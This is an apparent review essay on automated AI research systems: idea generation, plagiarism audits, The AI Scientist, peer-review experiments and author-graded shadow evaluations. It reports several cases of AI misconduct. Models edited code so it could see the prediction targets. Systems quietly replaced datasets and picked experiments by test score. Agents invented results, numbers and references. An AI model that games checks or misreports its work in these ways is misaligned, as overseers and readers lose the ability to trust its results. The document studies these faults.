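Experiments also help researchers improve an idea. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced how the ideas behind eight machine learning projects developed, and found that every change came from an experimental result or from something the researchers had read. In one project, researchers wanted a model to turn tables into sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. In their first experiments, it quickly learned to copy words from the table but not to write well. They kept the copying mechanism and replaced the rest with a language model that could already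 write. Si and colleagues ruled out such changes to keep the comparison fair, so they measured the ideas as first written. Researchers free to revise them might have gotten better results from either group of ideas.

Li and Chen also compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge reading only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to related papers didn't prevent this. Because nobody had tested the rewrites, some of those ten preferences may have been right. In conceptual work, almost every comparison between two versions of an idea lacks a test that would show which is better. Critics and counterexamples can still force an author to revise, and a mathematical derivation can settle some points, but readers then have to decide whether the revision is an improvement.

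### AI systems that test their own ideas

Paying people to spend 100 hours on each idea is too slow and expensive to repeat for thousands of ideas. Si and colleagues tried automating this work in 2024. Their agent wrote code that ran but often skipped or altered steps in the proposed method or the baseline, so the results were misleading.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with newer models. The system starts from a working program and an idea in ordinary language. A model writes ten sets of changes to the program and gets up to two chances to repair any that don't fit. The system then runs the first version that fits and records its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got at least 90% of their own ideas to run on one of the two test problems. This figure counts any run that produced a valid result, so it doesn't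 exclude code that failed to match the idea, which was the problem in 2024.

The two test problems were training a small language model faster and improving a method for teaching a model mathematics. In each round of the search, the AI system proposed 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined earlier ideas that had beaten the starting program, and others were meant to be new. Within ten rounds, the best idea had raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. Training time for the small language model fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far slower than the human record of 2.1 minutes.

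Most of the ideas worked much less well than the best ones. In the mathematics task, ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% accuracy, depending on the model that proposed them, compared with 48.0% for the unchanged program. Typical AI ideas also disappointed when people tried them in the 2025 study, although the models and tasks were different. The search succeeded because it used the scores to pick out the few ideas that worked.

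Si and colleagues also tried to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to produce better ideas by rewarding it according to each idea's experimental results. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25% to 34%, counting failed runs as zero, but the best ideas didn't get better. On the other task, the model's ideas became repetitive. Two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. Ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail to run, and failed ideas received no reward, so the training favoured simple ideas that were almost sure to run.

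Even these scores depended on human supervision. Early in development, models several times changed the program in a way that let it see the text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to block changes to the evaluation. They didn't test whether the improvements carry over to larger models or other data.

Running the experiments also takes a lot of computing power. In the training-speed task, each round of training the idea generator used 1,024 graphics processors. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that needs less, in which a second model predicts the results of experiments and those predictions replace many of the real runs. Researchers can check these predictions by running some of the experiments. If they trained a model to predict whether conceptual arguments are sound, they would mostly have to check its predictions against the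 opinions of other readers.

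## Checks for copied and repetitive ideas

In a blind review, a novelty score records how new one idea looked to one reader. The idea may still be old, because the reader may not know the earlier paper that contains it. Even an accurate score for one idea doesn't measure how much a thousand ideas from the same model differ from each other. They could all be variations on a few themes.

Si and colleagues encouraged reviewers in the 2024 ideation study to search online for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that a method wasn't novel. But reviewers had to score four qualities besides novelty in the same half hour, and a reviewer who finds no earlier paper can't easily tell whether one exists.

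### An audit that presumed copying

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to find the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from the 2024 study's generator, four example proposals that Si and his co-authors had published, and ten papers that the developers of the first AI Scientist had published. For the new proposals, each expert named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and chose three to check. Two experts checked the 14 published documents.

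The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

| Score | Meaning | All documents | Documents with a reply from source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
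| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 | 0 |

Source authors replied about 18 documents, and 12 of these had a final score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi report those 12, or 24% of the 50 documents, as plagiarised. They couldn't reach the source authors in six more cases, and counting those raises the share to 36%.

One document that scored 5 was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal from the 2024 study for estimating how confident a model should be in an answer. The model would write several solutions to a problem and judge how well each pair agreed. A program would turn these judgements into a network, the "resonance graph", and treat a tightly connected network as a sign of confidence. The audit matched each step to one in *Generating with Confidence* (2023), where the network appears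 as a "weighted adjacency matrix". Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who wrote that paper, agreed with the match. Three blind reviewers had each given the proposal 6 out of 10 for novelty. One of them had looked for earlier work with exactly the same idea and found none.

### Did the experts find too much?

People told to look for copying will find more of it, including some false alarms. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts that the study's hypothesis was that AI proposals contain significant plagiarism, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases "to support this thesis". The experts also chose which three of the five proposals to check, so they may have picked ones that reminded them of a paper. False alarms were a real problem, since a third of the accusations that source authors answered ended with a score below 4. Source authors are a useful check because they know their own work in detail, but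 they can also be quick to see their ideas in somebody else's.

Other errors would make the true share higher. The experts had limited time, and nobody checked the low-scoring documents for sources the experts had missed. If the six accusations without a reply held up as often as the others, the share would be about 32%.

A bigger limitation is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Si and colleagues removed one of the 50 human ideas they had collected because it essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract. That was a routine quality check, so this 2% can't be compared with the audit's 24%. Reviewers described many of the human ideas as small extensions of known methods, and an expert looking for copying might have given some of them a score of 4.

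Nine of the 40 audited proposals from the 2024 generator, or 22.5%, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. On the 2024 study's review form, a novelty score of 3 meant that a reader could find very similar ideas. If 22.5% of the study's AI ideas deserved that score, a rough calculation puts their average at about 5.05 instead of 5.64, and their lead over the human ideas would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.2. If an equally determined search also lowered 22.5% of the human ideas to 3, the lead would still be about 0.6. The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt the size of the AI ideas' lead in novelty, but it can't settle whether the lead was real.

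When the audit finds a match, it also can't show whether the model reworded a paper from its training data or arrived at the same method by combining common techniques, as researchers sometimes do independently. The idea isn't new in either case, but the difference matters for predicting how a model would do in a field with few published papers. The model would have little to reword there, but it might still make progress if it can reinvent methods.

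### Why automatic checks missed the sources

The generator already had a filter against copying. Claude searched Semantic Scholar for up to 100 similar papers, chose the ten closest and compared each one with the proposal. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals. All the documents that scored 5 in the audit had passed a check of this kind.

Gupta and Pruthi tested where such checks fail. They had GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into disguised proposals, a task Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. They then tested several detectors, including OpenScholar, a search system for academic papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism service.

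| Detector | Share of copies caught |
|---|---|
| Model given the source paper | GPT-4o 89.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.8% |
| Model searching Semantic Scholar | GPT-4o 68.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.3% |
| Model relying on memory | GPT-4o 32.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin | 0 of 36 |

The models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so most of the difficulty was in finding the source. This is unsurprising when a copy replaces the original's vocabulary, because a search for "resonance graph" won't easily lead to a paper about adjacency matrices. Real cases may be harder to catch, since they can draw on several papers and each test proposal came from only one. The test included no original proposals, so it can't show how often a detector would wrongly flag one as copied. Both models are old, and newer ones may search better.

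### About 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000

A model can also repeat itself. Si and colleagues had Claude write 4,000 seed ideas on each topic, and only about 200 per topic were distinct under a similarity threshold of 0.8, which they chose after looking at examples. The share of new ideas fell as Claude kept writing, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

Gupta and Pruthi ran the same generator on their own twelve topics with only 500 seed ideas each, and got 138 distinct ones. The comparison is loose because the topics were different, but generating eight times as many ideas seems to have produced less than 1.5 times as many distinct ones. This limits how much generating a huge pool and picking the best can help.

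The similarity measure is not a reliable test of whether two texts propose the same research. One of Claude's ideas was "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", and its nearest neighbour was "Quantum Superposition Prompting". In both, a model considers several answers at once and estimates its uncertainty from their distribution. Their similarity was 0.77, so they counted as two ideas. A pair called "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" scored 0.81 and counted as one. The measure could also merge two different ideas that use the same vocabulary, so the true number of distinct ideas could be above or below 200.

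Si and colleagues had no comparable figure for humans, and researchers who had to write 4,000 ideas about one narrow topic would repeat themselves too. The count also doesn't measure broader repetition, since two hundred distinct ideas can all follow the same pattern, such as combining two existing methods.

### The range of AI ideas compared with published work

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, published in July 2026, looks for repetition of this kind. It compares AI ideas with published papers, drawn about equally from three machine learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model summarised the main idea and picked the handful of earlier papers that had most influenced it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each wrote one new idea. The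 models ranged from Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.4-mini then sorted every idea, human or AI, into one of seven kinds of gap it was meant to fill and one of seven kinds of method. The gaps included a contradiction in the evidence, a missing explanation, an unrealistic assumption and a lack of connection between separate lines of work. Two of the authors checked the labels on 150 papers and agreed closely with the model. To compare a model with the human papers, the authors calculated

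½ × the sum, over the seven categories, of |AI share − human share|

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. For the kind of gap, the nine models scored between 0.35 and 0.52. Even the closest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have had to move about a third of its ideas to other categories to match the human papers.

Most of the difference came from the models' preference for connecting existing work. For machine learning papers alone, such connections motivated 59% to 82% of the AI ideas and 14% of the human ones. Across both fields, combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of AI ideas and 5% of human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, 34% of their ideas centred on integrating something, compared with 2% in the human papers, and under 1% centred on replacing something, compared with 9%.

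Good individual ideas didn't guarantee a wide range. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones, but the distribution of Claude's ideas was almost as far from the human distribution as Gemini's was. Using several models may not widen the range much. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from the same earlier papers, their ideas resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

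The instructions may have caused some of this, since they described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and asked it to synthesise a research gap. When the same two models received more neutral wording, the number of ideas about connecting existing work fell by 10% for Qwen3-8B and rose by 4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models proposed more such ideas when they received summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Letting them reason at length before answering also increased the share of these ideas, from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

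Even with neutral wording, the models and the human researchers had different tasks. A model given six abstracts and asked for one idea has an obvious reason to connect them. The human researchers had no such list, and may have started from a failed experiment or a problem that had bothered them for years. The comparison also set finished human work against a model's first attempts, as did the test of GPT-5.5's research questions. If researchers' first ideas also often take the form "combine A with B" and most of those never become papers, the comparison overstates the gap. A fairer test would compare the models' ideas with researchers' unpublished first ideas from the same abstracts. The nine models didn't include Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which researchers used in the 2026 tests of research agents.

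### What a narrow range would mean for conceptual work

A narrow range of ideas matters less when an agent can score hundreds of variations on a known method and keep the best. But progress in conceptual work often depends on somebody noticing that the question has been framed badly. Suppose researchers define deception as saying something false and ask a model for a thousand ways to improve the definition. If every answer refines what counts as a false statement, none will cover a system that misleads people using only true statements, and a single answer that questioned the framing would be more useful than all of them.

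Generating more ideas is an inefficient way around this. In a hypothetical case, the missing framing appears in one of every 100 ideas from a varied group of researchers, but in one of every 10,000 from a model. The chance that 300 ideas all miss it is then about 5% for the researchers (0.99^300) and about 97% for the model (0.9999^300). Nobody has measured the real rates for conceptual alignment work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* covers only science and engineering, where the distribution of human ideas may be quite different from that in philosophy.

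Connecting separate lines of work can also be valuable in conceptual research, such as applying an old argument from ethics or economics to AI systems. A person with an unusual framing can give it to a model and ask for variations, objections and examples. Developers can filter out proposals that resemble earlier ones, though a filter can only select from the ideas a model produces.

Undetected copying carries a particular risk in conceptual work. A copied argument may still be sound, but if several AI systems restate the same published argument in different words, a reader could mistake the restatements for independent arguments for the same conclusion. The source might also be harder to find than in the audit, because a prose argument has no algorithm whose steps an expert can match one by one.

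## Automated paper-writing systems and peer review

In the studies described so far, experts judged written ideas or ideas that other people had carried out. An automated scientist system produces a whole paper, which its developers can submit to a conference for reviewers to score. Since 2025, several machine-written papers have scored highly enough for acceptance. What these scores show depends on how many papers each system produced, how much people helped and how reliable the reviewers were.

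### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in 2024. The first version needed a template, a working program that trains a model and plots the results, and its experiments were variations on that program. The AI Scientist-v2, which followed in 2025, writes its own starting program. Yamada and colleagues describe both versions, which go through the same four phases, in a March 2026 *Nature* article.

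The system starts by having a language model build up a list of ideas in a field the user names, with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan for each. The model then searches Semantic Scholar and the web and drops any idea that looks too much like published work.

The template version then runs its planned experiments in order. The newer version first gets a basic program running, then tunes its settings, runs the experiments that test the idea, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries many versions of the program in a branching search, and starts the next stage from the best one. After every experiment, the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal.

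The model writes the paper by filling in a conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. It searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds and records a reason for each citation, which later guides how it uses the source. In the last phase, a program called the Automated Reviewer grades the finished paper.

### An outside test of the 2024 version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template version with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. A student spent about 15 hours writing the template.

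The system proposed ten ideas, and the researchers supplied two more as examples. The system labelled all twelve as novel, but several were well known, and papers on one of the researchers' examples already existed under the same name. Coding errors kept five of the twelve experiments from running. In the others, the system changed little of the template, adding about 8% to the program in the first round of editing and less after that.

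Code that ran did not always produce a meaningful result. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings of a method for estimating a model's accuracy with less compute than the standard method. The program left the setting at 2 throughout and didn't re-run the standard method, so the lower-compute method wrongly appeared to perform better. Four of the seven finished papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious errors.

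Each paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compare the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they find the speed and price remarkable. They used only one template and one dataset, with GPT-4o, which is now old. The same version of the system produced the ten papers in Gupta and Pruthi's audit for copied ideas.

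### The Automated Reviewer and its scores

The automated reviewer in the *Nature* article writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A model acting as a senior reviewer then reads them and decides whether to accept the paper. Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on the same papers. Because the model's training data might have included older decisions, they tested it separately on papers from 2025, after that data ended.

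The human comparison comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees decide independently on the same submissions. The conference had first tried this in 2014. The table treats one committee's decisions as correct and shows how well the other's matched them.

| Measure | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
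| Correct decisions | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. On this measure the Automated Reviewer matches the human committee, and Yamada and colleagues conclude that it performs on par with human reviewers. But it errs in the opposite direction, accepting about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, whereas the human committee often rejected papers that the other committee had accepted. On the older papers, a program that rejected everything would also have been right 65% of the time.

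This leniency matters a good deal when the task is to find out whether machine-written papers are good enough. The earlier reviewer, by contrast, was too strict. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, including five that conferences had accepted, it recommended rejecting nine. An LLM judge's strictness seems to depend heavily on the model and the instructions, so its scores are more useful for comparing papers than for deciding whether one meets a fixed standard.

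Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models from GPT-4 onwards and used the Automated Reviewer to compare the resulting papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores. Papers from the newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, scored on average close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference. Scores also rose when the system was allowed a larger branching search.

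Both trends are plausible, but each point on the graph of models averages only three or six papers, and no human graded those papers. The trends also don't show whether the research improved or just the writing.

### Three manuscripts at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues tested AI-generated papers with human reviewers by submitting three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on informative failures in deep learning and accepted 70% of submissions. Its reviewers read 43 papers and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones.

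One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the system's developers withdrew it, as they had decided in advance to do with every machine-written submission.

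One success in three is not impressive at a workshop that accepts 70% of papers. But the sample is too small to show whether the system is better or worse than a typical human author, because even if each manuscript had a 70% chance, there would be a 22% chance of one success or none. Sakana's researchers and their colleagues also reviewed the manuscripts themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop but none good enough for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

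People filtered the system's output at each stage but did not edit the ideas, code or text. They checked whether an idea fitted the theme, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the paper was formatted correctly. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to pick out those three. Checking that code does what a paper describes is a large part of judging research, and in this test people did it.

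### Faults that the finished paper hides

Workshop reviewers mostly see the paper, not how the system produced it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined that process in The AI Scientist-v2 and in Agent Laboratory, another system that can work without human help. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that could not have been in either system's training data.

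In one test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets for its experiments. When the researchers listed the best known score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores weren't listed. Agent Laboratory's choices didn't depend on difficulty, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

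Another test looked for signs that the systems had trained on the test answers. Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test items a wrong label, so a method that had learned the rule could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, rather than training on the test answers. The papers sometimes failed to mention the replacement, so a reader would see an excellent result on what appeared to be the original task.

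The most serious fault was that the systems sometimes used test scores to choose which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers set aside test data for a final measurement. If they run many experiments and report the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose one of five versions of an experiment to take forward. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst results in training had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that version before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

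Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could notice such faults by giving a language model a mix of sound and faulty projects. When the model saw only the paper, it classified 51% correctly, about the same as guessing. When it also saw the code and the log of everything the system had done, it classified 74% correctly, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand because those faults were rare in the systems' own work. Human experts might do better than this model, but they couldn't see from the paper alone any experiments that the system ran and left out.

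### Zochi and EvoScientist

Zochi, another AI research system, got a paper into the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading meeting for research on language processing. The main conference has a much higher bar than a workshop, but people had a larger part in the work. Luo and colleagues report that human experts had to verify Zochi's output before it began experiments, before it began writing, and when the paper was finished.

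These checks make it hard to say what the system contributed to the acceptance. An expert who stops a weak idea before the experiments begin may improve the final paper more than one who corrects its text. Zochi's success is good evidence that an AI system and its supervisors can together produce a paper for a major conference, but weaker evidence about what the system would have submitted alone.

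*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports six acceptances from six submissions. The system divides the work among three agents. One proposes up to 21 ideas and ranks them by comparing pairs, another writes and runs the code, and the third records lessons for later projects, such as a direction that failed or a way of preparing data that worked. The system uses the paper-writing module from The AI Scientist-v2.

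The lessons raised the share of programs that ran successfully from 34% to 45%, averaged over all stages. In the hardest stage, implementing the proposed method, the share rose only from 20% to 22%.

Lyu and colleagues chose six ideas and had EvoScientist develop them into papers for the AI Scientist track of ICAIS 2025, a new conference about automated research. The track accepted 26 of 82 submissions, including all six EvoScientist papers. If it had picked 26 at random, the chance of accepting all six would have been about 1 in 1,500, so luck is a poor explanation. One of the six also won the Best Paper Award.

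Acceptance rates depend on who submits, and a track for AI scientists probably attracted mostly machine-written papers, so the track may have been less demanding than ICLR even though both accepted 32% of submissions. The six acceptances therefore suggest that EvoScientist is better than most comparable systems, but they are much weaker evidence of how it compares with human researchers. Both human reviewers and an AI reviewer assessed the papers.

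### What an acceptance can show

Reviewers decide whether a paper meets the venue's standard after reading it for a few hours at most, usually without repeating the experiments. Acceptance is therefore decent evidence that a paper is competently written and has no obvious flaws, but weaker evidence that its results are right.

The decisions are also noisy. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of those papers were probably near the borderline, where small differences between reviewers decide the outcome. The acceptance or rejection of a machine-written paper might therefore have gone the other way with different reviewers.

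When review decisions are noisy, submitting more papers raises the chance that at least one is accepted. Suppose each of a system's papers has a 20% chance of acceptance. With three submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If ten companies each submitted three such papers, about five could announce that their system had passed peer review. If the others said nothing, the public would hear only about the successes, even though reviewers had rejected about 80% of the papers.

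Systems that produce many papers quickly make this problem worse. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper had an independent 3% chance of being accepted at a conference, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 95%.

Yamada and colleagues avoided selective reporting at the submission stage by fixing the number of manuscripts and reporting all three results. Lyu and colleagues also reported every submission. In both cases, though, people made selections before submission, so the success rates apply to chosen papers rather than typical output. Kong and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that fully autonomous systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of major venues.

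### A study of 117 papers with nothing left out

To examine typical output, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every paper generated for *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave three commercial coding agents short guidelines and 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. Each agent wrote three papers per area, for a total of 117 at about $9 each.

An AI reviewer from Stanford that reads only the manuscript gave papers by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10. That falls between its averages for human papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But this reviewer distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones poorly, since it scored the two groups only 0.25 points apart, while ICLR's human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart.

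Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper again with access to the code and results. Average scores fell for each agent, by 0.85 points for Claude Code and 0.42 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two of the researchers also checked each paper against its records.

| Agent and model | Score from manuscript alone | Paper doesn't match code or results | False references | Too few experiments |
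|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code produced the best-looking papers but sometimes invented results when experiments failed. Codex mostly reported what it had found but often ran only a small pilot study. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time running them. These differences are large enough that a single fabrication rate for AI agents in general would mean little.

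When Codex repeated eight of the areas on faster graphics processors, its average score from the reviewers who saw the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. This is consistent with Yamada and colleagues' finding about larger searches, because they used extra computing to generate more attempts to choose from, whereas Codex had faster machines but still designed experiments that were too limited.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a top venue. This verdict comes from AI reviewers and the researchers' own inspection, since no conference reviewed the papers. The researchers knew that agents had written the papers, and they mainly checked whether the numbers and references were genuine, which is easier than judging novelty. Conference reviewers, who would mostly see only the manuscripts, might have accepted a few, though some of those acceptances would have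 been mistakes given the faults in the records.

### An agent that chooses its own question

People chose the research area for all of these systems, and often decided which ideas to pursue. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left the specific question to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The instructions, from October 2026, only suggested societal problems that researchers could study with open data.

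The agent followed a written procedure. It listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024 and looked for judgements outside computer science that people couldn't make without them. It wrote at least twelve questions based on these judgements, then discarded any that failed certain checks, such as questions whose answers followed from definitions or couldn't be confirmed with public data. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the best five, and the agent chose one.

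Fujimura reports all five runs, each of which produced a finished paper without any research advice from a person. One was a pilot that Fujimura counted only after seeing three of the later results. The paper discloses this departure from the registered plan. The questions were sensible but narrow, such as whether satellite data could reveal changes in tree cover over a single year. Four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others. The agents had 77 candidate questions between them, so this overlap resembles the repetition other studies found in large pools of ideas.

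Interpreting the results was harder than carrying out the studies. Claude Opus 5.5 re-ran each first draft's calculations and reproduced the reported numbers, but found faults in the interpretation. In one study, the agent had planned a control in which it shuffled the satellite data. The shuffled data changed the result as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract reported the real data's effect without mentioning this. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that the study had not established an effect.

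Two more models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then reviewed each final paper twice. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini's scores averaged 3.0 for novelty and 2.6 for generality, and Muse's averaged 2.2 and 2.0. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the models judged the main answer partly predictable from how the agent had designed the study. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse's ratings were less certain for most of them.

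Nobody calibrated these ratings against human decisions, so they can't show whether a real workshop would accept the papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have raised or lowered the scores. The low marks for novelty and generality are still informative, because two models from different companies agreed on them, as did the reviewer that had re-run the calculations.

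How much the agent chose its own topics is also debatable. When its instructions named computer science as the field during development, the agent picked subjects such as document retrieval and ways of storing data for quick access. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about society. This edit largely determined which topics the agent proposed.

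### Papers that depend on an argument

Nearly all the papers in these tests report small computational experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one graphics processor or a few ordinary processors, and 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies with no theorems. Fujimura's agent ran its calculations on a laptop. None of the tests asked a system for a paper whose main contribution was an argument, such as a critique of a plan for aligning AI systems that nobody can yet build.

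The closest evidence comes from the reviews of EvoScientist's six papers. Reviewers praised the experiments in four of them but repeatedly complained that the papers offered little theory beyond their results. Lyu and colleagues accept the criticism and leave human researchers to explain why the results hold. An alignment paper that depends on an argument would be almost entirely that kind of explanation.

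These systems also rely on experiments to direct their own work. EvoScientist, for example, records a research direction as a failure when its code won't run or the new method does worse than an existing one. A conceptual paper would not provide this signal, and the automated reviewers tested so far are poor at telling good papers from bad ones by their text alone.

Logs would also help less with conceptual papers. With an experimental paper, an inspector can compare each reported number with the output of the code. The log of a conceptual paper might show that the system generated a strong objection and left it out of the paper, which would be like hiding a failed experiment. But if the system never generated the objection, it would not be in the log, and the reviewers would have to think of it themselves.

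## Open research questions graded by the original authors

In a shadow evaluation, AI agents work on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result instead of conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not made public, so the agents couldn't have looked up the findings or learned them in training. The papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

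Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, time on rented GPUs and full web access. It could hand work to subagents, which are separate instances of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

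### The two research questions

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a question about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves, such as caution or cheerfulness. Personas matter for safety because they affect, for example, how readily a model cheats on its training tasks. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If researchers train a model to be more formal and subtract the old weights from the new ones, they get a kind of direction towards formality. The agent had to find out whether researchers can combine such directions and use them to measure and control a persona, and whether the directions affect behaviour that the training didn't target.

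The other question came from the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as clinical or financial records. Given some labelled examples, it predicts the rest without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data and use a property specific to this kind of model.

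Both questions require experiments, but neither came with a score to maximise, so the agents had to decide what evidence would answer each question.

### The authors' verdicts

| Measure | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
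| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the personas paper, the agent studied five traits and found that training for the same trait several times produced similar directions. But at equal capacity, its method did no better than an existing one that changes a model's internal signals while it runs. David Africa, one of the original authors, couldn't see what the new method was for. He also objected that the agent had measured traits mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on formal text could score highly just by repeating formal vocabulary.

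In the TabPFN paper, the agent concluded that signals from inside the model did not help, and recommended an alarm based only on the model's predictions. This alarm beat two published methods on artificially altered data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data that had changed naturally, its score fell to 0.60. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, thought the alarm was either identical to an earlier method or part of another one.

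The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, nine of eleven co-authors expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews also impressed the original authors.

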